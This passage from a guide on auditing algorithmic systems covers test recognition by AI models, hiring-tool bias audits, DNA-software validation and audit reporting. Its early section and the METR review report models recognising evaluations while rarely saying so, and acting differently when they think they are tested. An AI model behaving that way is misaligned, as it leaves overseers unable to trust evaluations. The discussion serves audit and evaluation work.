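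The auditor can check whether the tested system is the one people use by sending the same résumés from two accounts, one in the audit firm's name and one that looks like an ordinary employer's. The auditor should alternate between the accounts on the same day and compare any difference in their results with the noise baseline. If the vendor has to set up the second account, the vendor should not be able to tell which requests are tests.

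### What a recognised test is worth

A model may also recognise a test from the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change what it does. Auditors want models to have evaluation invariance, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines as behaving consistently whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better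 or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

Auditors cannot reliably tell from a model's written reasoning whether it recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If auditors removed only the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested, they would therefore keep most of those in which it recognized the test.

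When a model recognises a test, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones, because the model may behave worse elsewhere. Bad behaviour might result from the model's belief that nobody could be hurt, but that belief may be wrong. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its real targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

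### Sampling ordinary use

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone", so he wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect an audit. Sampling ordinary use avoids several problems, because real users send the requests through the live service, with no auditor's name attached.

Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish testing from real use. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The figures don't show whether Claude's behaviour differed, but an auditor who looked only at the benchmark would be studying a model that shows signs of test awareness far more often than it does with users.

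Jacob Steinhardt objected that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. One reason is that samples often miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. And if a new benefit starts in April, auditors can't learn from March's conversations how the chatbot will handle claims for it, but they can find out by testing it.

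Auditors therefore still need tests, but they can check whether the tests are representative by replaying real cases. The auditor randomly selects 500 recent applications that the current version of the résumé scorer has decided, sends them through the access used for the audit, and counts the decisions that differ from the recorded ones. Suppose 9% differ, compared with a noise baseline of 4% on another 500. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 8 percentage points, so the tested system probably isn't behaving like the live one. A missing log entry, a substituted model or different treatment of the auditor's account could each cause this. The replay can't show which, so the auditor needs to investigate before publishing anything else.

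The replay has to protect applicants' privacy without altering their applications, since removing a name can change a decision. The vendor can keep the full records on its own computers and run the auditor's comparison program there while the auditor watches. The auditor takes away only the counts, with very small groups merged so that nobody can identify a person from them. The auditor, not the vendor, should draw the random sample and should check the number of records against another source, such as the vendor's invoices to employers.

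Realistic inputs make the remaining tests more representative too. AISI studied when AI systems disclose what they are, and found that people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. In ambiguous situations, only 31% of people asked about identity directly. Wording and context affected the answers more than the choice of model did, so a narrow set of neat questions could have misrepresented every model in the study. For the résumé scorer, realistic inputs would include spelling mistakes, employment gaps and badly scanned pages, in about the proportions employers receive.

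Some doubt will remain, and the auditor should state it beside the result. Apollo Research did so when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Fortune (2025) reported, it could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. For the résumé scorer, the statement might read:

*These results apply to version 4.2 between 1 and 14 March. When we replayed 500 live applications, 4.6% of decisions differed from the recorded ones, compared with 4.0% between identical test runs. We could not establish whether the system recognised our other tests.*

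If the vendor refuses to allow a replay, the auditor should report the refusal instead, because readers then have only the vendor's word that applicants get version 4.2.

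## Why an audit can meet its standard and miss the fault

An auditor can test the right version of a system, through an account the vendor doesn't recognise, and still miss a serious fault because the audit criteria don't cover it. This can happen even when a law or published standard supplies the criteria. New York City has such a law for hiring tools, and American forensic laboratories have such a standard for software that analyses DNA.

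### What New York City requires

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use certain hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define how much influence the output must have on a hiring decision. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other evidence.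 An employer who gives a résumé score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore needs no audit. *Auditing Work* (2024) points out that two employers could use the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether the law applies to them.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. Suppose a tool produces these results, where group B's ratio is 30% divided by 40%:

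| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is below 0.8, but eight more selections from group B would have been enough to meet the rule.

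Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 must publish the figure but may keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, although federal, state and city bans on discrimination still apply. DCWP's rule includes an example audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and it lists impact ratios of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women without comment.

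The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 people in group A and 12 of 40 in group B, the ratio would still be 0.75. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time for the larger groups. DCWP has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance.

For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. This ratio can hide a large difference among the best scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone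 and colleagues (2023) criticise the measure for this reason in *Local Law 144*. They argue that neither it nor an earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias, and they found the same weakness in real recruitment data.

### A lottery that passes

Suppose the tool ignores the résumés and gives each applicant a 30% chance of selection, at random. With 500 applicants in one group and 400 in the other, the impact ratio has about a 97% chance of exceeding 0.8. But two runs on the same applicant would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The auditor cannot detect this from the data the law requires, which normally contain one decision per application.

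The lottery's results would look worse if the groups were small. DCWP's "culture fit" example divides 168 applicants into 14 combinations of sex and race, some with only four members. A lottery among these applicants would almost certainly produce several ratios below 0.8, so an employer with few applicants could publish alarming figures about a tool that treats every group alike.

A consistent tool can also be completely biased. If a tool advances every man and rejects every woman, its flip rate is zero, and the bias shows up only in the impact ratio, which is also zero. A tool that rejects everyone over 50 might pass both tests, because the required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. If the groups being compared have similar ages, their selection rates will be similar too.

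*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that equal impact ratios do not show that a tool treats individuals without bias or judges their qualifications accurately. It recommends adding counterfactual tests, such as changing only the name on a résumé.

Auditors can add such tests, since DCWP describes its calculations as minimum requirements. Some auditors have gone beyond the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for this law that also examine how the organisation controls the risk of unequal outcomes and how it decides which harms to address first. Those additions are sensible, but an organisation could have good procedures for managing bias and still use a system that makes decisions by chance.

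### How the choice of data changes the ratio

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law requires the employer to obtain an audit, even if the vendor built the tool and holds the records.

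In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe spending more than a year looking for published audits and finding 116, in 44 reports. They cite an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), which found 13 reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that many tools could be in breach of the rule.

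DCWP's own example of a selection tool shows that leaving out a few people can change an audit's result. The tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. It also assesses 250 people of unknown sex or race, whom the calculation leaves out. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, counting them would lower the ratio below 0.8, with the other figures unchanged. The employer must publish the number of unknowns, but not how many of them the tool selected. The auditor may not infer people's race, for example from their names, which avoids one source of error but leaves the data incomplete.

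Pooling data from several employers can hide bias as well. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1. Even an employer with plenty of its own data may rely on the pooled figure if it contributed that data to the pool, and the employers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

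When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. If the auditor invents equally strong résumés for every group, the ratio measures how the tool treats equal résumés, but real applicants may differ in ways that the tool penalises.

The employer can also limit the data to one region or period if the summary discloses this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

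Two auditors can reach different results from the same data because DCWP lets them leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of it. In DCWP's selection example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. An auditor who includes them reports a lowest ratio of 0.79, and one who leaves out every category under 2% reports 0.81. Leaving them out is defensible, because selecting one more of the 17 would raise their ratio to 0.90. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could work out the missing ratio, though a job applicant probably would not.

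### Audit washing

An audit that follows the rules can make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Gerchick and colleagues recall that early news coverage described Local Law 144 as making companies prove that their software "is free from racial and gender bias", but an impact ratio cannot prove this.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to mean the false assurance a company gains from an audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards. For example, Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period the assessment covered. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, so passing one reveals little about whether the company meets anyone else's.

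Audit washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. The person who calculates a ratio of 0.98 for the 30% lottery has done the arithmetic correctly and can truthfully sign a statement that the audit followed the law. Audit washing can also be deliberate. In what Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking", an auditor tries several datasets or models and reports the one with the best figures.

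### DNA software that passed five audits

An employer knows that an impact ratio of 1 is better than 0.5, even if the law sets no threshold. But *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found audits in forensic science that stated no measure of success.

Probabilistic genotyping software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA. It is especially useful when the sample contains DNA from several people. Its output is a likelihood ratio,

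LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

where E is the DNA evidence, H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unknown person did so instead. An LR of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. Values below 1 point away from the suspect.

A laboratory must do its own test of the software before using it in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues treat this test as an audit, although the auditor is a customer who wants to use the product. The relevant standard, ASB 018 from 2020, is meant to make laboratories establish which kinds of DNA sample the software is reliable for, so that they do not use it on others.

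The researchers found five public audit reports from four laboratories. Two of the reports came from New York City's medical examiner, and all five covered versions of STRmix, which its makers say laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases. The researchers listed every action that ASB 018 requires and read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed. On that reading, all five audits complied. The researchers then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve at each stage of an audit and compared the reports with those aims.

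An analyst using the software has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the LR a great deal. The audits by the Maryland State Police and the Palm Beach sheriff's office gave the software the true number, so they couldn't detect this problem. The medical examiner's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates. The analysts put the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then excluded some true contributors.

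The audits also lacked thresholds for failure. In Maryland's audit, up to 1.3% of results were false positives and up to 16% were false negatives, depending on the test, yet the laboratory concluded that the software performed "as expected". The laboratory had not stated in advance what it expected, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure. The medical examiner's first audit described some false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

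The auditors treated consistency between repeat runs the same way. In that first audit, they ran the software several times on the same inputs and judged the results "close" because they were within one order of magnitude for all but a four-person mixture. One run could therefore give an LR nearly ten times another's. The laboratory's later audit treats an LR between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. With variation of that size, a sample could score 400 on one run and 3,000 on the next, which would turn an inconclusive result into evidence against the defendant. Palm Beach did not measure repeat-run variation in its new version and relied partly on its tests of an older one.

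None of the five audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. In several, the auditors assumed that a trained analyst would notice and correct a wrong result, but did not test whether analysts could.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. The standard does not define what laboratories must do to "address" accuracy and precision, "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, or perform "sufficient" studies. The samples must represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the laboratory does not have to write down what that casework is. Three of the five audits were complete before the standard existed and could still comply with it, so those laboratories could have continued without changing their practices.

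In one federal case, the court counted the software's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting its results. Other federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had validated. A defence lawyer will find it harder to argue for exclusion on that ground if the audit never set a range.

The study has limits. The five public audits may not be typical of the roughly 100 that Jin and colleagues expected to exist. The lenient reading shows what the standard permits, not what an accreditor would accept. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, and their courtroom experience guided what the team looked for. The study did not retest STRmix, so its evidence about the audits doesn't show how often the software is wrong.

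### Would a second auditor agree?

The STRmix reports suggest how much two competent auditors can differ. Maryland tested the software's ability to identify contributors on 17 five-person mixtures, and the New York medical examiner's 2021 audit used 40. If the software had made no mistakes on either set, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would have been about 16% in Maryland and 7% in New York. Under ASB 018, both laboratories could have called the software's performance "high". But they tested different versions, so differences in their results need not come from the auditors.

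A fair comparison would give several teams the same version, the same access and the same criteria, and keep them apart until they had all reported. The overlap in their findings could then show how much they had probably missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it found about a third of all the faults, there are about 30:

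N ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30.

The two teams found 18 faults between them, so about 12 remain. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, so more than 12 probably remain.

In much of the field, two auditors might not look for the same things. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 review of 58 documents, found more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 qualities. The average document covered seven. Given how often each quality appeared, two audits that chose their qualities independently would share about two. Consistency appeared in 39.7% of the documents, but the reviewers used that label for everything from stability to "justifiability". Two audits that both covered consistency might therefore have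 measured different things.

Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. These figures come from searches in late 2024 and cover only audits of how an AI system works with its other components and surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Researchers who propose methods have reason to make theirs different, so working auditors' methods may vary less.

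### The case for and against fixed standards

Fixed standards would make audits easier to compare. Because Local Law 144 prescribes a formula, Gerchick and colleagues could combine the results of 116 audits in one dataset, even though the reports came in many formats. The German Marshall Fund argues that common standards also guard against audit washing, since a company cannot choose its own measure of success. ASB 018 illustrates the problem with loosely worded standards.

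However, auditors tend to do only what the standard requires. Local Law 144's formula is about as precise as a standard can be, and two auditors who make the same choices about data and categories will get the same ratio for the 30% lottery. Their agreement makes the audit reliable, but neither has learned that the tool ignores the résumés. A precise formula also lets vendors adjust a tool until its ratios look good without making it any better at judging applicants.

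Jin and colleagues suggest that a standard should be strict about the steps of an audit and flexible about the numbers. It need not impose the same error rate on every laboratory, but it should require each one to state in advance what rate it would accept and which samples it plans to analyse. It should also specify who must carry out each part of the work. Jin and colleagues want people other than the standard's users, including defence lawyers, to help write it, because laboratories have an interest in flexible wording.

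For the résumé scorer, such a standard might require the auditor to choose the maximum flip rate, the sample size and the exclusions in advance, without prescribing them. It should also reserve part of the auditor's time to look for faults that nobody listed, even though auditors will spend that time differently and their reports will be harder to compare.

Whoever writes the standard can test it before anyone relies on it. They can plant faults in copies of a system and give the copies to auditors who do not know which faults are there. If most of the auditors follow the standard correctly but miss the same fault, the standard needs another requirement. The 30% lottery would be an easy fault to start with.

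## Writing the audit report

Few readers of an audit can repeat its tests, so an employer choosing a hiring tool, or an applicant rejected by one, has to rely on the report. The report should let them work out what the auditor tested and how far to trust the result, and make the result hard to exaggerate.

### The parts of a report

The table shows what each part might contain for an invented tool that approves or refuses personal loans.

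| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.1 of the tool, with the lender's live settings |
| Dates | Tests from 4 to 15 May; report signed on 12 June |
| Criteria | Three promises in the lender's published policy, with thresholds agreed on 20 April |
| Access | Given: a test account, the version log and two staff interviews. Refused: the program's code |
| Method | How the auditor chose 2,000 past applications, altered some of them and ran them |
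| Results | Every test, passed or failed, with counts and 95% confidence intervals |
| Findings | One of high severity (income format) and one of low severity (rounding errors in refusal letters) |
| Limits | No joint applications; no check on whether borrowers repaid |
| Auditee's response | The lender accepts the first finding and disputes the second |
| Conclusion | Version 3.1 met one criterion and failed two; signed by the lead auditor |

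The report should list the access that the lender refused, because a refusal limits the conclusions. It should also list gaps in the evidence. Early in the audit report that X (2024) published under European law, the auditor answered "No" to a question about whether the report covered every obligation that applies to the platform, because it left out those with too little evidence to support any conclusion. Readers who see that answer are less likely to assume that the platform met the omitted obligations.

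The results should include the tests the tool passed and the reasons for the sample size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of large online platforms, calls for auditors to justify both the sample size and how they drew the sample.

Auditors should rank findings by how many people a fault affects, how badly it affects them, and whether they can correct it. Statistical significance is a poor guide to severity. For example, Humantic AI's shift in Openness was statistically significant but tiny.

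Auditees usually see a draft and can correct mistakes in it. They can also press for softer wording, so the report should record what changed. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. The report should also clearly separate the auditee's statements from the auditor's. Google (2024) did this in its YouTube audit by attaching a separate list of the rules its management believed it had complied with.

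### A specimen finding

Here is how the auditor might write up the more serious finding on the loan tool.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Under the lender's published policy, applicants may state their income by the month or by the year without affecting the decision. We agreed with the lender before testing that the choice should change no more than 1% of decisions beyond the noise baseline. |
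| Evidence | We ran 1,000 applications with yearly incomes, then again with the same incomes stated by the month. The decision changed for 70 applicants (7%): 58 went from approval to refusal and 12 from refusal to approval. When we ran another 1,000 applications twice without altering them, 10 decisions (1%) changed. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.7). |
| Consequence | Stating income by the month lowered the approval rate by 4.6 percentage points (3.0 to 6.2). Since the lender installed version 3.1, 12,000 applicants have done so. If they resemble our sample, about 550 fewer of them got loans than would have done with yearly figures (360 to 750). Severity: high. |
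| Recommendation | Convert every income to a yearly figure before scoring it. Repeat this test on the corrected version. Offer a new decision to everyone whom version 3.1 refused after they gave a monthly income. |

The estimate of 550 people is less certain than the flip rate because it assumes that people who state their income by the month are similar to other applicants. They may earn less and be closer to the cut-off, in which case the true number could be higher.

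The auditor can't identify the cause without seeing the code. The tool might be treating some monthly figures as yearly ones, or it might have learned from past data that people who give monthly figures repay less often. Converting the incomes should work in either case, provided the tool no longer sees which format the applicant used. The repeat test would show whether it worked.

Auditors can easily forget the last recommendation. A corrected tool helps future applicants, but does nothing for those who have already lost a loan.

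### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much evidence supports the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "the tool complied with the criterion in all material respects", where "material" means large enough to affect a reader's decision. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and makes a weaker statement, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the tool did not comply".

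The European Commission requires reasonable assurance for platform audits and defines it as "high but not absolute". The accountancy firm BDO (2025) audited X to this level under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements.

Suppose an auditor runs 30 loan applications twice and no decision changes. The auditor can report that nothing has come to their attention, but the result is compatible with a flip rate as high as 9.5% (the 95% upper bound). Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed sample size, so the report should also state the numbers. Limited assurance is cheaper and can be sensible when little is at stake, but a customer who doesn't know the convention may think the weaker statement means the system was shown to be consistent.

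Even reasonable assurance covers only the criteria the auditor tested. The loan tool met its criterion for repeat runs because it changed only 1% of 1,000 decisions, and the agreed limit was 2%. The lender could therefore advertise, with some justification, that "independent auditors confirmed that our tool repeats its decisions". Many borrowers would take this to mean the tool is fair, although the same audit found that it penalised people for stating their income by the month.

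A narrow favourable conclusion is easy to misread because the favourable part fits in an advertisement and the version, date and criteria usually don't. Most readers also don't know what else the auditor could have tested, so they cannot notice what is missing. The auditor can make the conclusion harder to misuse by putting the pass and the failure in one sentence:

*Version 3.1 repeated its decisions within the agreed limit, but it changed too many of them when applicants stated the same income by the month, and we did not test whether it treats different groups of people equally.*

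The contract can require the lender to quote the whole sentence or none of it.

### The three opinions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, such as protecting children or handling reports of illegal content:

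- "positive" if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks, for example about its controls;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

The overall opinion is positive if all of these conclusions are positive, negative if any is negative, and positive with comments if there are comments but no negative conclusions.

The comments can contain serious criticism. Auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the Commission's rules call for "positive with comments". In such a case, a reader who looks only at the grade would miss the comments, which are the most useful part of the report.

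The latest complete round of reports came out in late 2025. KPMG (2026), another accountancy firm, found that 79% of the individual conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. A year earlier, 11% had been negative. Yet KPMG also counted 19 platforms with a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, an adult video site, received a positive one, and only Snapchat received one that was positive with comments. (KPMG treated Facebook and Instagram separately.)

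Both sets of figures can be true because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If an auditor assessed 50 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the platform would have less than a 5% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. The overall opinion is therefore the same whether a platform failed one duty or twenty. According to the journal Compact, Wikipedia's was the only one of 19 reports in the first round without a negative conclusion.

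Auditors have been strictest about duties that are easy to check. In the 2025 round, 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the rule that a platform must promptly tell people what it decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. The duties to assess and reduce risks to society are much vaguer. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only X received negative conclusions on these duties. Auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure, so a platform could pass with countermeasures that did not work.

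Platforms are still publishing the 2026 reports, but at least one auditor has done more than check paperwork. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again declined to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports don't address whether the companies are keeping people safe. Stripchat's positive audit opinion, for example, doesn't make it the safest large platform in Europe.

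### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois takes a different approach to the companies that build the most capable AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

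The audit covers the section of the Act that requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer writes the plan, and a vague one could be easier to follow than a demanding one. A favourable audit would therefore mainly show that the developer had done what it promised. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, for consistency or anything else.

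The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material departure and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the plan;
- the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
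- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act does not explicitly require the report to list any access the developer refused or to state a level of assurance, though a careful auditor would do both. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, but it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. A second auditor checking the work might then find that the first had kept very little evidence.

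Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer may remove material when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

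DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain it sometimes, because the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests. Perhaps the Attorney General could get one during an investigation, but the Act does not set out a procedure.

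Finding auditors may also be difficult. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, expects a shortage at first because few firms combine auditing and AI skills. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, describes the law as requiring a profession that does not exist, though that may be an exaggeration. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

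| | Digital Services Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | One of three grades for each duty and overall | A description of compliance, with no fixed grades |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Not specified |
| Public copy | Three months after the audit ends | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| Copy for the government | Complete | Redacted |

The European grades are easier to compare across companies, but the Illinois descriptions could be more informative if auditors write them frankly. The bigger difference, shown in the last row, is that a European platform may remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the published report but must then send the complete text to the Commission and explain the removals.

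### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can agree with a company and still publish a good deal of bad news. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the danger that its models might be misaligned, meaning they might pursue aims the company did not intend. Anthropic's argument consisted of eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was widespread but unknown to the company.

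*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

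How long the conclusion holds depends on why the July models were safe. If good training made them safe, more capable models trained in the same way might be safe too. If they were safe because they could not do enough damage, the conclusion becomes less reliable with every gain in capability. A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit the reasons, which readers most need to judge the next model.

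METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published risk report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgement, but they know that the withheld evidence makes the company look worse, which is more useful than knowing only that something was left out.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions after the company commented on a draft. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a right of veto is more troubling than a right to redact, because readers can see that a report has been redacted but may never learn that a vetoed one existed.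 An auditor who accepts a veto should at least keep the right to announce that the company has used it.

### How much to publish

Companies have three main arguments against publishing a full audit report. The report may contain trade secrets, such as how a lender weighs income against debt. It may help attackers, for example by describing what a company's monitoring does not detect. And if it includes the test cases, a vendor can tune the next version to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

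All three are reasonable, but readers need enough detail to check the auditor, because the auditee usually pays for the audit. Jin and colleagues showed that audits of DNA software had missed important faults, but they could do so only because four laboratories had made their audits public. The DSA Observatory read 19 reports and found that auditors were mostly checking procedure. If those audits had stayed private, the public would have known only that independent auditors had carried them out.

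Each argument justifies withholding a different part of the report, so none justifies withholding all of it. The argument about test cases is the easiest to address. The auditor can publish the method, the counts and a few examples, keep the remaining cases for the next audit, and release them once they are no longer in use. Before testing starts, the auditor can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file of cases, which is a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single letter would change the code, so readers can check the released cases against it to confirm that nobody has altered them.

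A security flaw usually needs to stay secret only until the company fixes it, so the report can give a date for publishing the details. Trade secrets may need protection for longer, but a lender can keep its formula secret and still disclose that 7% of decisions changed when the income was formatted differently. The company should not be the only judge of what counts as a secret.

A regulator with the full text could check whether each redaction was necessary. The European system allows this, but the Illinois Act does not clearly do so. Any full report that the state obtains is already exempt from public-records requests under the Act, so giving the Attorney General an explicit right to the unredacted text would expose few secrets to competitors. Where no regulator has that right, the auditor should negotiate before starting work for permission to disclose whether the auditee made redactions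 and whether any conclusion depends on the redacted material. METR had both permissions for its November review of Anthropic.

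## What happens after the report

A finding stays open until the auditor has evidence that the fault is gone. The auditee first has to accept the finding, trace the cause, repair it and let the auditor test the repair. Many findings never complete these steps, and when a system does improve after an audit, the audit may not be the reason.

### Accepting or disputing a finding

In the loan example, the lender accepted that monthly incomes changed too many decisions but disputed the finding about rounding errors in its refusal letters. An auditee should rerun the auditor's cases before it responds. If the lender gets 10 changed decisions where the auditor got 70, one of them is probably using the wrong version, and they can find out by running the cases together.

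Some disputes are about judgement instead. The lender may agree that its letters misstate incomes by a few dollars but argue that this harms nobody. The auditor can lower the finding's severity if the argument is good. If not, the auditor should record both positions and leave the finding open, since otherwise an auditee could close any finding by disagreeing with it.

An auditee that disputes a finding may still act on it. The New York City Comptroller followed up on an audit of the Equal Employment Practices Commission, which checks the employment practices of city agencies. The commission had implemented all three recommendations, although it had disagreed with two and had not responded to the third. The audit did not concern an algorithm, but it shows why auditors should check what an auditee did as well as what it promised.

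### Finding the cause

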